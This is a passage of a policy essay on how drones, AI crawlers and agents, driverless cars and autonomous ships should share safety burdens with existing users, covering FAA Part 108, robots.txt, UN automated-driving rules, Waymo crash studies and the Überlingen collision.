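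Under a least-cost test, the case for making everyone else adapt grows stronger as the newcomers become more numerous. A company could therefore strengthen its claim to priority just by launching more drones. This applies even more to software agents, since copying one costs almost nothing. Calabresi treated justice as a constraint on cost-cutting. The party that can fit the equipment most cheaply also doesn't have to be the one that pays for it.

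Drone companies disagree about whether sensors should be required. Ambrose, in *Rulemaking Watch*, reports that Amazon Prime Air wants every Part 108 drone to detect and avoid aircraft that don't broadcast. Amazon says its sensors also help with birds and kites. Wing, another delivery company, opposes a requirement because of the added weight and complexity. Companies that already carried such equipment tended to support a requirement, perhaps partly because their competitors would then have to buy the equipment too, but their flights also show that drones can meet one.

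Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's version of the test, the newcomer looks like the better one to adapt. A drone delivery company plans its routes, records every flight and can spread the cost of a sensor over thousands of deliveries. A paraglider pilot knows little about the drones in the area, so she can't tell whether a new transmitter is worth buying, and she may have no practical way to carry one.

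Even pilots who buy a portable ADS-B transmitter may get less protection than they expect. AOPA says ADS-B is unreliable at low altitude and the proposed portable transmitters would send signals only from aircraft to aircraft. The proposal didn't explicitly require drones to carry receivers. A drone operator relying on ground stations could therefore fail to detect an aircraft that its pilot had equipped as the FAA wanted.

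The transmitter wouldn't help the pilot see the drone, either. Drones would not transmit ADS-B under the proposal, according to an analysis by the Experimental Aircraft Association, a pilots' group, quoted in General Aviation News (2025). FAA officials told GAO that transmissions from so many drones could saturate the frequencies that crewed aircraft use. One-way visibility can work only when the drone is responsible for avoiding the aircraft.

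### The argument over the final rule

Drone operators mainly object to the current system of individual waivers. AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry's trade association, argues that this system prevents companies from expanding. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects routine flights to help emergency response and infrastructure inspection as well as deliveries. Many operators also supported the new priority rule because it would reduce the need for expensive sensors. But their case against waivers doesn't depend on drones having priority, since a standard approval process that required sensors would also replace waivers, though at a higher price.

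More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments the FAA received discussed right of way. Some commenters objected that different priority rules in different places would cause confusion. AOPA makes the same point about population categories, which pilots can't recognise from the air, so a pilot could lose priority mid-flight without knowing it. Ten aviation groups, including balloonists, parachutists and aerial firefighters, signed a joint statement calling for drones to detect and avoid all crewed aircraft in all airspace.

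The FAA reopened the consultation for 14 days in January 2026 and posed seven questions. They all concerned ways to make crewed aircraft electronically detectable, including whether suitable transmitters were already on sale, rather than the sensors that drones should carry. In its notice, the FAA wrote that commenters who wanted drones to bear more of the cost had offered no solutions to the practical problems others had raised. But these commenters had proposed that drones detect every aircraft, which would remove one of those problems because pilots would no longer have to yield to drones they can't see.

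The FAA envisages drones and other aircraft exchanging location data in both directions. A week after the consultation reopened, GAO reported that the FAA hadn't set out who would do what, or by when. The Department of Transportation accepted GAO's recommendation that the FAA do so. Congress wants a plan for the wider airspace system by May 2027, five months after the legal deadline for Part 108. So the FAA may decide who has to yield well before the technology for two-way exchange exists.

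*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA still had not issued the final rule by 3 December 2026, four days before the deadline. The White House office that reviews regulations had been considering it since 10 July. The rule's contents remained uncertain. Ambrose expected the final version to reaffirm crewed aircraft's right of way in at least some low-altitude airspace. But Pete Meachum, the transport department's chief of staff, said the final rule would be very similar to the published proposal (FedScoop, *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*).

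### Four ways to share the burden

Part 108 is a compromise in which pilots do not have to buy a transmitter but lose priority without one. There are four simpler arrangements.

| Settlement | Who pays | Who remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer yields | Drone operators, for sensors and lost payload | Aircraft that the sensors miss |
| Everyone equips | Existing owners | Aircraft that can't carry the device, or whose device fails |
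| Separate space | Whoever loses access | People who stray across the boundary |
| Subsidised equipment | Taxpayers or newcomers | Aircraft that still have no working device |

If drones yield, pilots can carry on as before, provided the sensors work. AOPA wants this, but it would make some drone flights uneconomic, which may put more delivery vans on the road.

The US ADS-B mandate shows how slowly a requirement for aircraft to carry new equipment takes effect. The FAA proposed the rule in *Automatic Dependent Surveillance—Broadcast (ADS–B) Out Performance Requirements* (2007), more than twelve years before it took effect in January 2020. It applies only in specified airspace, mainly around busy airports and at higher altitudes. Aircraft built without electrical systems, such as gliders and balloons, are generally exempt, and the government can let sensitive flights switch their transmitters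 off. A universal mandate at low altitude would need similar exceptions, so a drone that relied on these transmissions would still encounter aircraft it couldn't detect.

The Commercial Drone Alliance wants such a mandate for all crewed aircraft below 500 feet, with drones continuing to yield to those that comply. NBAA, a business aviation group, also supports electronic visibility for everyone, but its members worry about giving drones presumptive priority. Supporting transmitters is compatible with opposing priority for drones, because the law can still require a drone to yield to an aircraft whose position it receives.

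The European Union combines equipment requirements with designated airspace. A member state can designate an area as *U-space*, where digital services coordinate drone flights. Since January 2023, EU rules have required crewed aircraft there to make themselves continuously visible to those services, unless they are under air traffic control. Regulators accept ADS-B Out, a low-power transmitter or a mobile-phone connection. Drone operators receive the resulting traffic information and must act to avoid collisions. Where crewed aircraft are under air traffic control, controllers can move the boundaries of the drone area to keep them apart from drones.

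A European pilot without a transmitter must stay out of designated areas, whereas a US pilot without one could enter most low airspace under Part 108 but would lose priority. The European rule is easier to understand, and it doesn't require the pilot to avoid drones she can't see. But each new designation may close off an area where glider pilots have flown for years. If states designated most low airspace, U-space would in effect make transmitters mandatory.

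AOPA would like the government to subsidise portable transmitters, as it did with rebates before the 2020 mandate. If a suitable device cost $500, equipping the 17,000 aircraft without electrical systems would cost $8.5 million. Shared among 1.18 million commercial drones, that is about $7 each, or $144 each if only 5% flew beyond their operators' sight and contributed. Equipping other aircraft that don't transmit their position would cost more, but drone operators could probably afford considerably more.

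A combination of measures looks better than any one alone. Drone operators could pay for the transmitters and still have to yield, and use extra sensors where aircraft are likely to be flying without broadcasting their position. General aviation groups told GAO that ADS-B plus another means of detection would be the safest arrangement at present. Sensors might be unnecessary where crewed aircraft hardly ever fly, but operators should have to show that this is true of the places they use.

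### Must a website opt out, or must an agent ask?

Website owners have had a similar argument with the operators of automated programs since the 1990s. In 1994, the software developer Martijn Koster proposed a partial answer, a text file called robots.txt in which an owner lists the pages that *crawlers* (programs that download web pages automatically) should not fetch. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a formal version in 2022 as RFC 9309.

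Under that standard, a crawler that finds no such file may fetch anything. If a server error keeps the crawler from getting the file, it must at first assume that everything is off limits. Compliance is voluntary, and the standard states that its rules are "not a form of access authorization".

Coase's reasoning about the cost of bargaining helps explain why this arrangement lasted. A search engine could never have contacted every website's owner, but an owner could write the file in a few minutes and usually wanted the visitors that search engines sent. The case is weaker when a company collects pages to train an AI model and sends back few visitors, or when its crawlers burden the server. An owner may also need to know each crawler's name, because a rule against all of them would also turn away search engines.

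In 2025 an IETF working group called AI Preferences began drafting a common vocabulary so that owners can state how others may use their material, for instance in training AI models. They could put the statement in robots.txt or send it with each page. They would no longer have to track the name of every new crawler, but they would still have to opt out. Similarly, EU copyright law has since 2019 permitted commercial text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder expressly objects.

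Permission can be practical at scale if an intermediary administers it. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers unless the site owner allowed them. It could change the default for many sites at once, so under Calabresi's test it may be a cheaper cost avoider than the site owners or the AI companies. Sites that don't use such a service get no benefit.

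Google says its tools for fetching a page at a user's request generally ignore robots.txt because a person asked for the page. This is reasonable for one reader and one page, but less so when an agent opens 500 pages to answer a single question. Robots.txt was also not designed to govern what an agent does on a site, such as placing an order or submitting a complaint.

It's also unclear whose permission the agent needs. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that shops in customers' Amazon accounts. Perplexity argued that the customer's permission was enough, while Amazon insisted that outside agents also needed the store's. A customer can accept risks to her own account, but she can't accept them on behalf of the service's other users, whom a no-added-risk requirement protects.

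Letting agents read public pages at a modest rate unless the owner opts out is a defensible default, because asking every owner first would be a far greater burden than the harm it prevented. An agent's operator should ask before the agent changes something on someone else's system or uses much of its capacity, because the operator knows what the agent is about to do and the owner can't list every possible action in advance. If an old site has no robots.txt, its owner may never have heard of it.

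The freight port's booking system isn't a website, so it has nowhere to publish such a file. But only five firms want to connect agents to it, and each could call the port first. The port could then limit each agent to its share of the spare capacity before any queue formed.

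## Performing at least as well as a careful human

A *human benchmark* compares an AI agent with a person doing the same job. A regulator can therefore apply it to a single product before launch, whereas a no-added-risk requirement compares a road or a port before and after the agent arrives. In June 2026 the UN forum that writes vehicle standards applied a human benchmark to driverless cars, voting for rules under which an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. How strict the rules are depends on what such a driver would do, and manufacturers will have a large say in deciding that.

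### The average driver, the careful driver and the best driver

The *average driver* is a statistic, the number of crashes in a place divided by the number of miles people drive there. It includes crashes by drivers who were drunk, exhausted or texting. A *competent and careful driver* has ordinary skill but is sober, rested and paying attention. The *best driver* has unusually quick reactions and a long clean record, and few people could match them for a whole working day.

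Suppose people drive 100 million miles in a city. Drunk and distracted drivers cover 10 million of those miles and have 200 injury crashes, while everyone else covers 90 million and has 180. The average is 380 ÷ 100 = 3.8 crashes per million miles, but the careful drivers' rate is 180 ÷ 90 = 2. The best drivers might have a rate of 1. An automated car with 3 crashes per million miles would crash about 21% less often than the average driver but 50% more often than a careful one.

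That car's effect on the city's safety depends on which drivers it replaces. Crashes will fall if its passengers used to drive themselves home from bars, but they will rise if its passengers used to ride with sober taxi drivers, and some of the additional crashes will involve pedestrians. A careful-driver benchmark prevents this increase, at least on average. The stricter best-driver benchmark would also reject a car with 1.5 crashes per million miles, even though that car is safer than almost everyone now on the road.

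In a 2024 survey that Consumer Reports (2026) cites in comments to the US government, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted looser ones. These results don't establish which human should be the benchmark for those standards.

Engineers can turn the careful-driver standard into a test by defining a *reference driver*, a simple model of how such a person reacts. An earlier UN rule on automated lane-keeping, Regulation No. 157, includes one for when another car cuts in. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, so at 60 km/h the car travels about 19 metres before it begins to slow. If the modelled driver would avoid the crash, the automated car must avoid it too.

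A model of how an attentive human would respond starts when the danger appears, but careful people often act before that. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran out from behind an SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its model estimated a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating whether the car had been cautious enough for a school's drop-off time. The car may well have reacted faster than any attentive driver travelling at 17 mph, but a careful driver who saw children and parked cars might have been travelling at 10 mph.

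### What the UN rules require

The forum voted for two texts with the same technical basis, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the law firm Covington, explains that they cover systems that can do all the driving within a stated operational domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which the system may be used. Some of these systems can ask a person to take over. The rules exclude ordinary driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control.

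According to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, a system must meet the human benchmark and must also not create unreasonable risk for its occupants or other road users. This wording includes people outside the car, but a comparison based on all crashes could still hide a higher risk for one group of them. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the negotiations, reports that an expert from Sentient Futures, a group concerned with animals, proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the working group postponed the question.

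Draft guidance treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it, taking national differences into account. They may build a reference driver, compare the system's behaviour with good driving practice, or combine approaches, and the guidance does not presume that any of these is better. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that manufacturers who use data on human drivers should select and process it appropriately. In the example above, a manufacturer that left drunk drivers in its data would aim for 3.8 crashes per million miles when it should aim for 2.

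Consumer Reports calls the comparison with a hypothetical driver a sound basis but insufficient without objective criteria. That seems right, because two companies could each pass by choosing a different model of a careful driver. But with a single fixed model, engineers could tune a car to beat it in the tested situations and neglect the rest.

The rules deal with this mainly through the *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as the central part of the draft regulation. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car, when turning across a cycle lane, hits cyclists no more often than a careful driver does. It would argue that the sensors detect cyclists in all the conditions where the car may drive, and that the car gives way whenever they do.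 The evidence might come from simulations, a test track and public roads. An assessor could ask whether the simulations included cyclists without lights. If they didn't, the claim would fail for night driving, even if the car had passed every test.

Manufacturers must also have a *safety management system*, a set of procedures for finding hazards, checking changes and correcting faults. Auditors examine this system, which must cover the product's whole life, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. A safety case describes a car at one moment, but the manufacturer may change the software the following month. The audit gives a regulator some reason to trust the new version too.

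Once cars are on the road, manufacturers must monitor them, report dangerous events to the authorities (urgently in the worst cases), and send periodic reports on wider trends. Each car must store safety-relevant data. Consumer Reports wants US reports to include the miles driven under automation, because 20 crashes in a million miles and 20 in a hundred million would otherwise look the same.

The value of a safety case depends on how well it is reviewed. Under Regulation No. 185, a government approval authority examines it, but US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly steps in afterwards. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, a US safety case could become a paperwork exercise. The rules also have drafting faults. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in October 2026 Britain listed requirements that had no matching assessment provisions and a definition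 of "critical occurrence" that it considered logically inconsistent.

### Driving carefully without blocking the road

A car could avoid nearly every collision by driving very slowly and stopping whenever it was unsure. But this would delay other people, and some drivers would overtake it dangerously. Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of Regulation No. 185 therefore deals with unreasonable disruption of traffic.

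The rule is hard to apply because all driving makes other people adjust. A British proposal of April 2026 for the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), gives three examples of normal interaction: joining a main road from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights, and waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. Drivers behind may have to change speed each time, but the automated car has not broken the rule. The proposal sets no time limit after which waiting becomes unreasonable, so authorities will have to judge that from the situation.

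This provision extends the benchmark beyond crashes, so it also protects people who would not appear in an accident report, such as bus passengers stuck behind a robotaxi that won't turn left.

### Who is bound, and from when

On 30 July 2026 the UN Secretary-General notified the parties to a 1958 agreement on vehicle standards of draft Regulation No. 185. Under the notice (United Nations, 2026), the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object by the end of January 2027. It would enter into force on the day of adoption, except in countries that had objected or said they would not yet apply it. The vote in June therefore did not by itself bring the regulation into force.

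Countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals. A manufacturer that gets a car approved in Japan, say, doesn't have to repeat the process in Germany.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. Twelve parties, including both countries and the European Union, established it by consensus on 24 June 2026, with Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstaining. The regulation is a template and isn't directly binding. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party should start the process of adopting some or all of it into national law, and should give the forum written reasons if it finds it can't.

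China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. NHTSA is updating voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until July 2027. The UN has also not finished its guidance on what "competent and careful" means. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date it could be adopted, after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect.

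### What the crash records show

Waymo's researchers have published the most detailed peer-reviewed evidence on driverless cars. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2025) covers driving up to January 2025. It compares the crashes Waymo had to report to NHTSA with crashes by human drivers, matched by vehicle type, road type and location.

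Collisions between vehicles at junctions showed the largest improvement. Waymo had 96% fewer of these collisions that caused an injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer that set off an airbag. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common. None of the 11 crash types examined showed a statistically significant increase.

The human baseline in this comparison is the average for all drivers, including drunk ones. If careful drivers have half the average crash rate, roughly as in the earlier example, Waymo's 96% reduction at junctions would still be a 92% reduction compared with careful drivers. A car that crashed only 30% less than average would crash more often than careful drivers do.

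Some disputes remain. The researchers work for the company they were evaluating, which also supplied the mileage, although it publishes both this and its crash data. People often don't report minor crashes, while a robotaxi company has to report nearly all of them, so analysts adjust the human figures upwards. A larger adjustment makes the robotaxis look better. The results also come from a few mostly warm cities and provide little evidence about driving in snow. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) lists one attempt to standardise such analyses, the RAVE framework, which is a set of best practices for comparing human and automated crash data.

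Newer human-driven cars are a harder baseline to beat, because many have automatic emergency braking. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, examined liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* Waymo had two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer than the about 26 expected for human drivers. The reduction was still 90% compared with recent human-driven models only.

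*A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) reports a less favourable result. It compared records of 2,100 crashes involving automated or driver-assistance systems with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. Automated vehicles did better in most situations, but their odds of a crash were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and about twice as high when turning. These figures come from crash records without the matching mileage. If automated cars did more of their driving at dawn or dusk, more of their crashes would happen then, however well they drove. The finding therefore doesn't establish that they are five times as dangerous at those hours, but it is a good reason to collect mileage by time of day.

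### Harm inside the car and outside it

A total count of injuries makes robotaxis look safer than they are, because they often travel empty, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt. For example, a human-driven car and an empty robotaxi might have identical crashes, each injuring one pedestrian. If the human driver is injured too, the robotaxi's crash has half as many injuries, even though it was no safer for the pedestrian.

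Regulators therefore need separate figures for people inside and outside the automated car. For those outside, the reductions Kusano and colleagues found for pedestrians and cyclists are more relevant than any overall rate. Liability claims also help because they mostly concern harm to other people, but they leave out crashes for which the company wasn't responsible.

If an automated car brakes more suddenly than people expect, the driver behind may rear-end it. The law will usually blame that driver, even if the crash would not have happened with a careful human in front. Kusano and colleagues don't include rear-end collisions among the reductions they highlight, so the evidence for a benefit there is weaker, although they found no significant increase either.

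Counting every crash regardless of fault also has a drawback, because it includes crashes that even a careful driver could have done little to avoid. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another vehicle. A regulator should probably count such crashes for automated and human-driven cars alike, then examine separately whether the automated car helped cause them.

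### Why deaths take so long to rule out

Injury crashes are frequent enough to compare after tens of millions of miles, but deaths are much rarer. If a car has a true rate of r deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). The highest rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

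After 100 million miles without a death, self-driving cars could still have a true rate as high as 3 deaths per 100 million miles. The US rate in 2024 was about 1.2, so they could be two and a half times as deadly as the average driver.

Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers, whose fatality rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

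| What a record with no deaths must rule out | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the average US driver, 2024 | 1.2 | 250 million |
| Worse than a driver with half the average rate | 0.6 | 500 million |
| Worse than average for pedestrians | about 0.22 | 1.4 billion |

The last row uses pedestrians' share of US road deaths, which is roughly 18%. Showing that driverless cars are no deadlier to pedestrians therefore takes more than five times as many miles as showing it for everyone together. If one death occurs, the upper bound is about 4.7/n, so the requirement in the first row rises from 250 million miles to about 395 million.

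Large fleets have made these distances easier to cover than they were in 2016. A company with 2,500 cars that each drove 100 miles a day would cover 250 million miles in 1,000 days. But it would probably change its software many times in that period, and miles driven by an old version are only partial evidence about a new one. The US average also includes motorways and country roads, so a service confined to slow city streets should be compared with a different, probably lower, death rate, which would take even more miles to demonstrate.

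Counting more frequent events can give an answer sooner. The two injury claims in the Swiss Re study, for example, are consistent with an expected number as high as about 6.3, a quarter of the 26 expected from human drivers. The European Commission has also proposed tracking near misses and risky behaviour. It tested simple measures on recordings of ordinary US drivers that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. One measure, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rank a crash as riskier than a stretch of normal driving in about 88% of random pairs. Automated cars may crash for reasons that following distance doesn't capture, so a regulator would need to check that the measure works for them too.

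### Grading air traffic control agents as trainees

Some jobs already have a human benchmark: a professional examination. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts one from NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company. New NATS trainees take a five-month basic course in which they direct simulated aircraft through a fictional airspace called Medway. The British regulator's requirements determine what the course covers.

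The researchers tested the examination on two prototypes to find its weaknesses and give the developers feedback. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while Falcon plans each aircraft's route by generating many possible plans and repeatedly improving the best ones. Like human trainees, both could practise on about 30 exercises but didn't see the examination beforehand. An instructor watched three half-hour simulations and graded each skill on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then considered all the reports together. A candidate could fail for a repeated flaw in technique but rarely for one small mistake.

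The assessor judges each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate passes by being satisfactory in all of them, not by reaching a fixed score.

The examination needs an expert's judgement because the course defines safety as more than minimum separation. Aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, but NATS also teaches trainees to issue instructions that will keep aircraft separated even if the controller says nothing more. Suppose two aircraft are converging and a controller plans to turn one of them in three minutes. If she remembers, they never come too close and no violation would be counted. An instructor would still mark her down, because a failed radio could have caused a collision.

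The trial held the agents to the standard of a trainee on a basic course, which is well below that of a licensed controller. The agents used a direct connection to the simulator instead of a radio, so the trial did not test radio communication. It also did not test human factors such as recovering from mistakes. Both agents were unfinished and neither was a language model, so the results do not establish an upper limit on what current AI could do.

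Carvell and colleagues tested whether instructors mark consistently by mixing recordings of human trainees with recordings of the agents and having at least seven instructors assess each of 19 runs. Other professions that already train and license people could do the same. But this takes a lot of expert time, and three half-hour simulations can't rule out a rare failure.

### What would a careful clerk do?

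The freight port with five booking agents has no licensing exam for clerks, so it would have to describe a careful clerk itself. She checks that chemicals aren't going into a food bay, and she queries an order for 400 containers from a customer who normally sends 4. If the crane dispatcher is struggling after a storm warning, she holds back changes that can wait. She avoids leaving a booking half-finished when she goes to lunch. The port could test agents on each of these, with a few experienced clerks as judges.

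Statistics could also accumulate quickly. Suppose a careful clerk sends a dangerous container to the wrong bay once in 100,000 requests. By the 3/n rule, the agents would need 300,000 requests without such a mistake to show that they do at least as well. Together they send 100 requests a minute, so this would take 50 hours. But the rule assumes that future work resembles the test, and those 50 hours might not include a storm or a new type of cargo.

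Even if the port has a reliable error rate for the agents, and it is lower than the clerks', total mistakes could still rise because the agents send many more requests. Suppose a careful clerk makes a harmful mistake once in 10,000 requests, and an agent once in 20,000. In a ten-hour day, the clerks send 18,000 requests and make 1.8 mistakes on average, while the agents send 60,000 and make 3. The dispatcher and the ground crew now face 4.8 mistakes a day, up from 1.8 before the agents were added.

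The forwarders could fairly reply that the port is handling more cargo, which is a good reason to measure mistakes per container moved. That may change the result again. If a clerk needs one request per container and an agent needs five because it keeps rebooking to save money, the clerks make one mistake per 10,000 containers and the agents make one per 4,000, two and a half times the clerks' rate.

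Copies of an agent can also fail together. A thousand clerks will misread forms in different ways and at different times, so their colleagues catch many of the mistakes. If all five firms use the same model and it misreads a new hazard code, chemicals could arrive in the food bay from every firm on the same morning. The agents' average error rate over a year might still look better than the clerks'. Carmakers face a similar problem with software shared across a fleet, and the European Commission has proposed that the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures.

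A per-action benchmark is worth having as a minimum, since an agent that is worse than a careful clerk at a single booking shouldn't be making thousands of them. The port would also need to limit total harmful mistakes per day to the level the dispatcher and ground crew faced before, and limit how many bookings one version of an agent can change before a person checks a sample. If the clerks still made 1.8 mistakes a day, allowing the agents any mistakes would let the total rise. The forwarders would have to offset those mistakes elsewhere, perhaps by paying for an automatic check that also caught some of the clerks' errors.

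## Being recognisable and predictable to people and other machines

An AI agent may handle each booking well and still make other people's work harder, because they can't tell what it is or what it will do next. Three properties help others work alongside it. An agent is *recognisable* if others know that it is an agent and whose it is. It is *predictable* if they can anticipate its next action early enough to prepare. It is *coordinated* if its actions fit with what they are doing.

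Being recognisable doesn't guarantee being predictable, or vice versa. Drivers recognise an ambulance with its siren on but can't be sure which side it will pass them on. Two colleagues who meet in a corridor know each other but may still step into each other's way.

A good explanation doesn't supply any of the three. Suppose an agent at the hypothetical freight port moves a container of paint from bay 4 to bay 9 at 2:10 a.m. It records a clear and truthful reason: rain is coming and bay 4 floods. But the agent uses the same login as the forwarding firm's clerks, so the crane dispatcher doesn't know that software made the change. The agent wrote its explanation afterwards, so she couldn't have anticipated the move, and she has just sent two people to sweep bay 9.

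### Two instructions for one aircraft

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for both was working at two screens because his colleague was resting. Maintenance had shut down the main telephone lines and the visual part of the ground system's collision alert. Both aircraft had TCAS II, the cockpit system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision.

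German accident investigators later reconstructed the last minute.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports by radio that it is descending on a TCAS advisory |
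| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended until they collided.

The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. Without TCAS on either aircraft, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended, and they would probably have missed each other. The controller didn't know that TCAS had issued an advisory. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, but he didn't register the call. TCAS could not receive the controller's instruction.

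The investigators found that international guidance on which instruction to follow was incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided 17 months earlier after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. In November 2003 ICAO made the order of priority explicit. A pilot must follow a TCAS advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A controller who learns of an advisory must stop directing that aircraft until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

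Putting TCAS first made sense because it updates every second and coordinates both aircraft. But a clear rule giving priority to the controller might also have prevented this collision. Two authorities can safely issue instructions to the same people if everyone knows in advance which one prevails and the other is quickly notified when it is overruled. The 2003 rule settled which one prevails, but the controller still usually learns of an advisory from a busy pilot's radio call.

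### Alerts that engineers still develop separately

*Danger of interactions between uncoordinated automated systems* (Deneufchâtel, 2026) summarises Opinion No. 21 of Europe's Air and Space Academy (AAE), which includes that delay as one of its concerns. Controllers have their own collision warning, short-term conflict alert, which works independently of the system in the cockpit. A controller responding to it can therefore give an instruction that contradicts an advisory from the cockpit system. Since Überlingen, aviation has relied mainly on human procedures to prevent this, and technical links between the two systems remain limited.

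Two other pairs of systems have similar problems. Cockpit and ground terrain warnings use separate databases, and although they rarely contradict each other, their inconsistencies can cause confusion. On runways, ground systems combine several sensors, some of which can detect vehicles that aren't transmitting, while the planned cockpit systems rely only on ADS-B position broadcasts. If a maintenance truck without a transmitter strayed onto the runway, the tower could get an alert while the pilot's display didn't show the truck.

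The AAE wants an automatic data link to notify controllers when an aircraft has carried out an advisory. At Überlingen, the controller could have learned of the advisory before he repeated his instruction if a link had reported it as soon as TCAS issued it. The academy also wants regulators to check every new device for uncontrolled interactions with existing ones, and wants the European regulator to define how all the parties should work together.

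Its recommendation that aircraft carry out advisories automatically is more debatable. Automation would remove slow or contrary responses by pilots, which were common around Boston in 2005. But pilots would also find it harder to reject an advisory that would take them towards a glider TCAS can't detect.

### What ships expect of one another

Ships on the open sea usually have no controller, so their crews depend on shared expectations. The international collision regulations of 1972 set most of these. When two powered ships are crossing, the one that has the other on its right must keep out of the way. The second ship must hold its course and speed, because the first ship's crew is planning around it. The second ship may manoeuvre once it is clear that the first isn't giving way, and must do so once action by the first ship alone can no longer prevent a collision.

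The regulations also require a manoeuvre to be large enough for another crew to notice, and warn against a series of small changes. Three minutes after a 5-degree turn, a ship travelling at 15 knots is only about 120 metres to the side of its old track, which is less than the length of many cargo ships. A 30-degree turn would put it about 700 metres away. Software that minimised fuel use might make several small turns that each left a safe distance, but a fishing skipper watching on radar couldn't tell whether the ship had detected his boat.

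A ship's lights at night show other vessels what kind of vessel is approaching and whether it can manoeuvre normally. For example, two red lights, one above the other, mark a ship that can't keep out of the way. The 1972 regulations don't include a light to show that a ship has nobody on board.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has been drafting a code for autonomous ships. It is keeping the collision regulations and expects autonomous ships to comply with them, under a human master who may be ashore. In June 2025, the IMO scheduled a voluntary code for adoption in May 2026 and a mandatory version for adoption by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. Until then, each country decides whether to apply the code to its own ships.

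With this approach, a fishing skipper can treat an autonomous ship like any other. But some of the rules are hard to turn into software, because the rules allow a ship to depart from them to avoid immediate danger and refer to the ordinary practice of seamen, which sailors learn largely from experience.

### Should automated cars carry a special lamp?

For cars, a UN task force has drafted a regulation on marker lamps that would light up when an automated system is driving. The proposed colour, turquoise, comes from an American engineering standard. GlobalAutoRegs summarises drafts that differ over which lamps to require. One would require front and rear lamps but leave side lamps optional. The task force chair's proposals would also require rear lamps, plus side lamps on medium-sized trucks and minibuses.

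The lamps would come on automatically in countries that require them and stay off in countries that prohibit them. Japan wants the regulation finished without delay. The European Commission and the Netherlands have reservations about turquoise and have suggested consulting the UN's road-safety forum.

Pedestrians often look for eye contact before they step into the road. The person in an automated car's driving seat may look straight at them without controlling the car, and pedestrians could dangerously mistake this for a sign that the driver will stop. A lamp showing that the car is driving itself could correct that mistake. It would also help a police officer who sees someone reading at the wheel. The lamp makes the car recognisable but does not make it predictable, since cars from two manufacturers could show the same lamp and behave quite differently at a junction.

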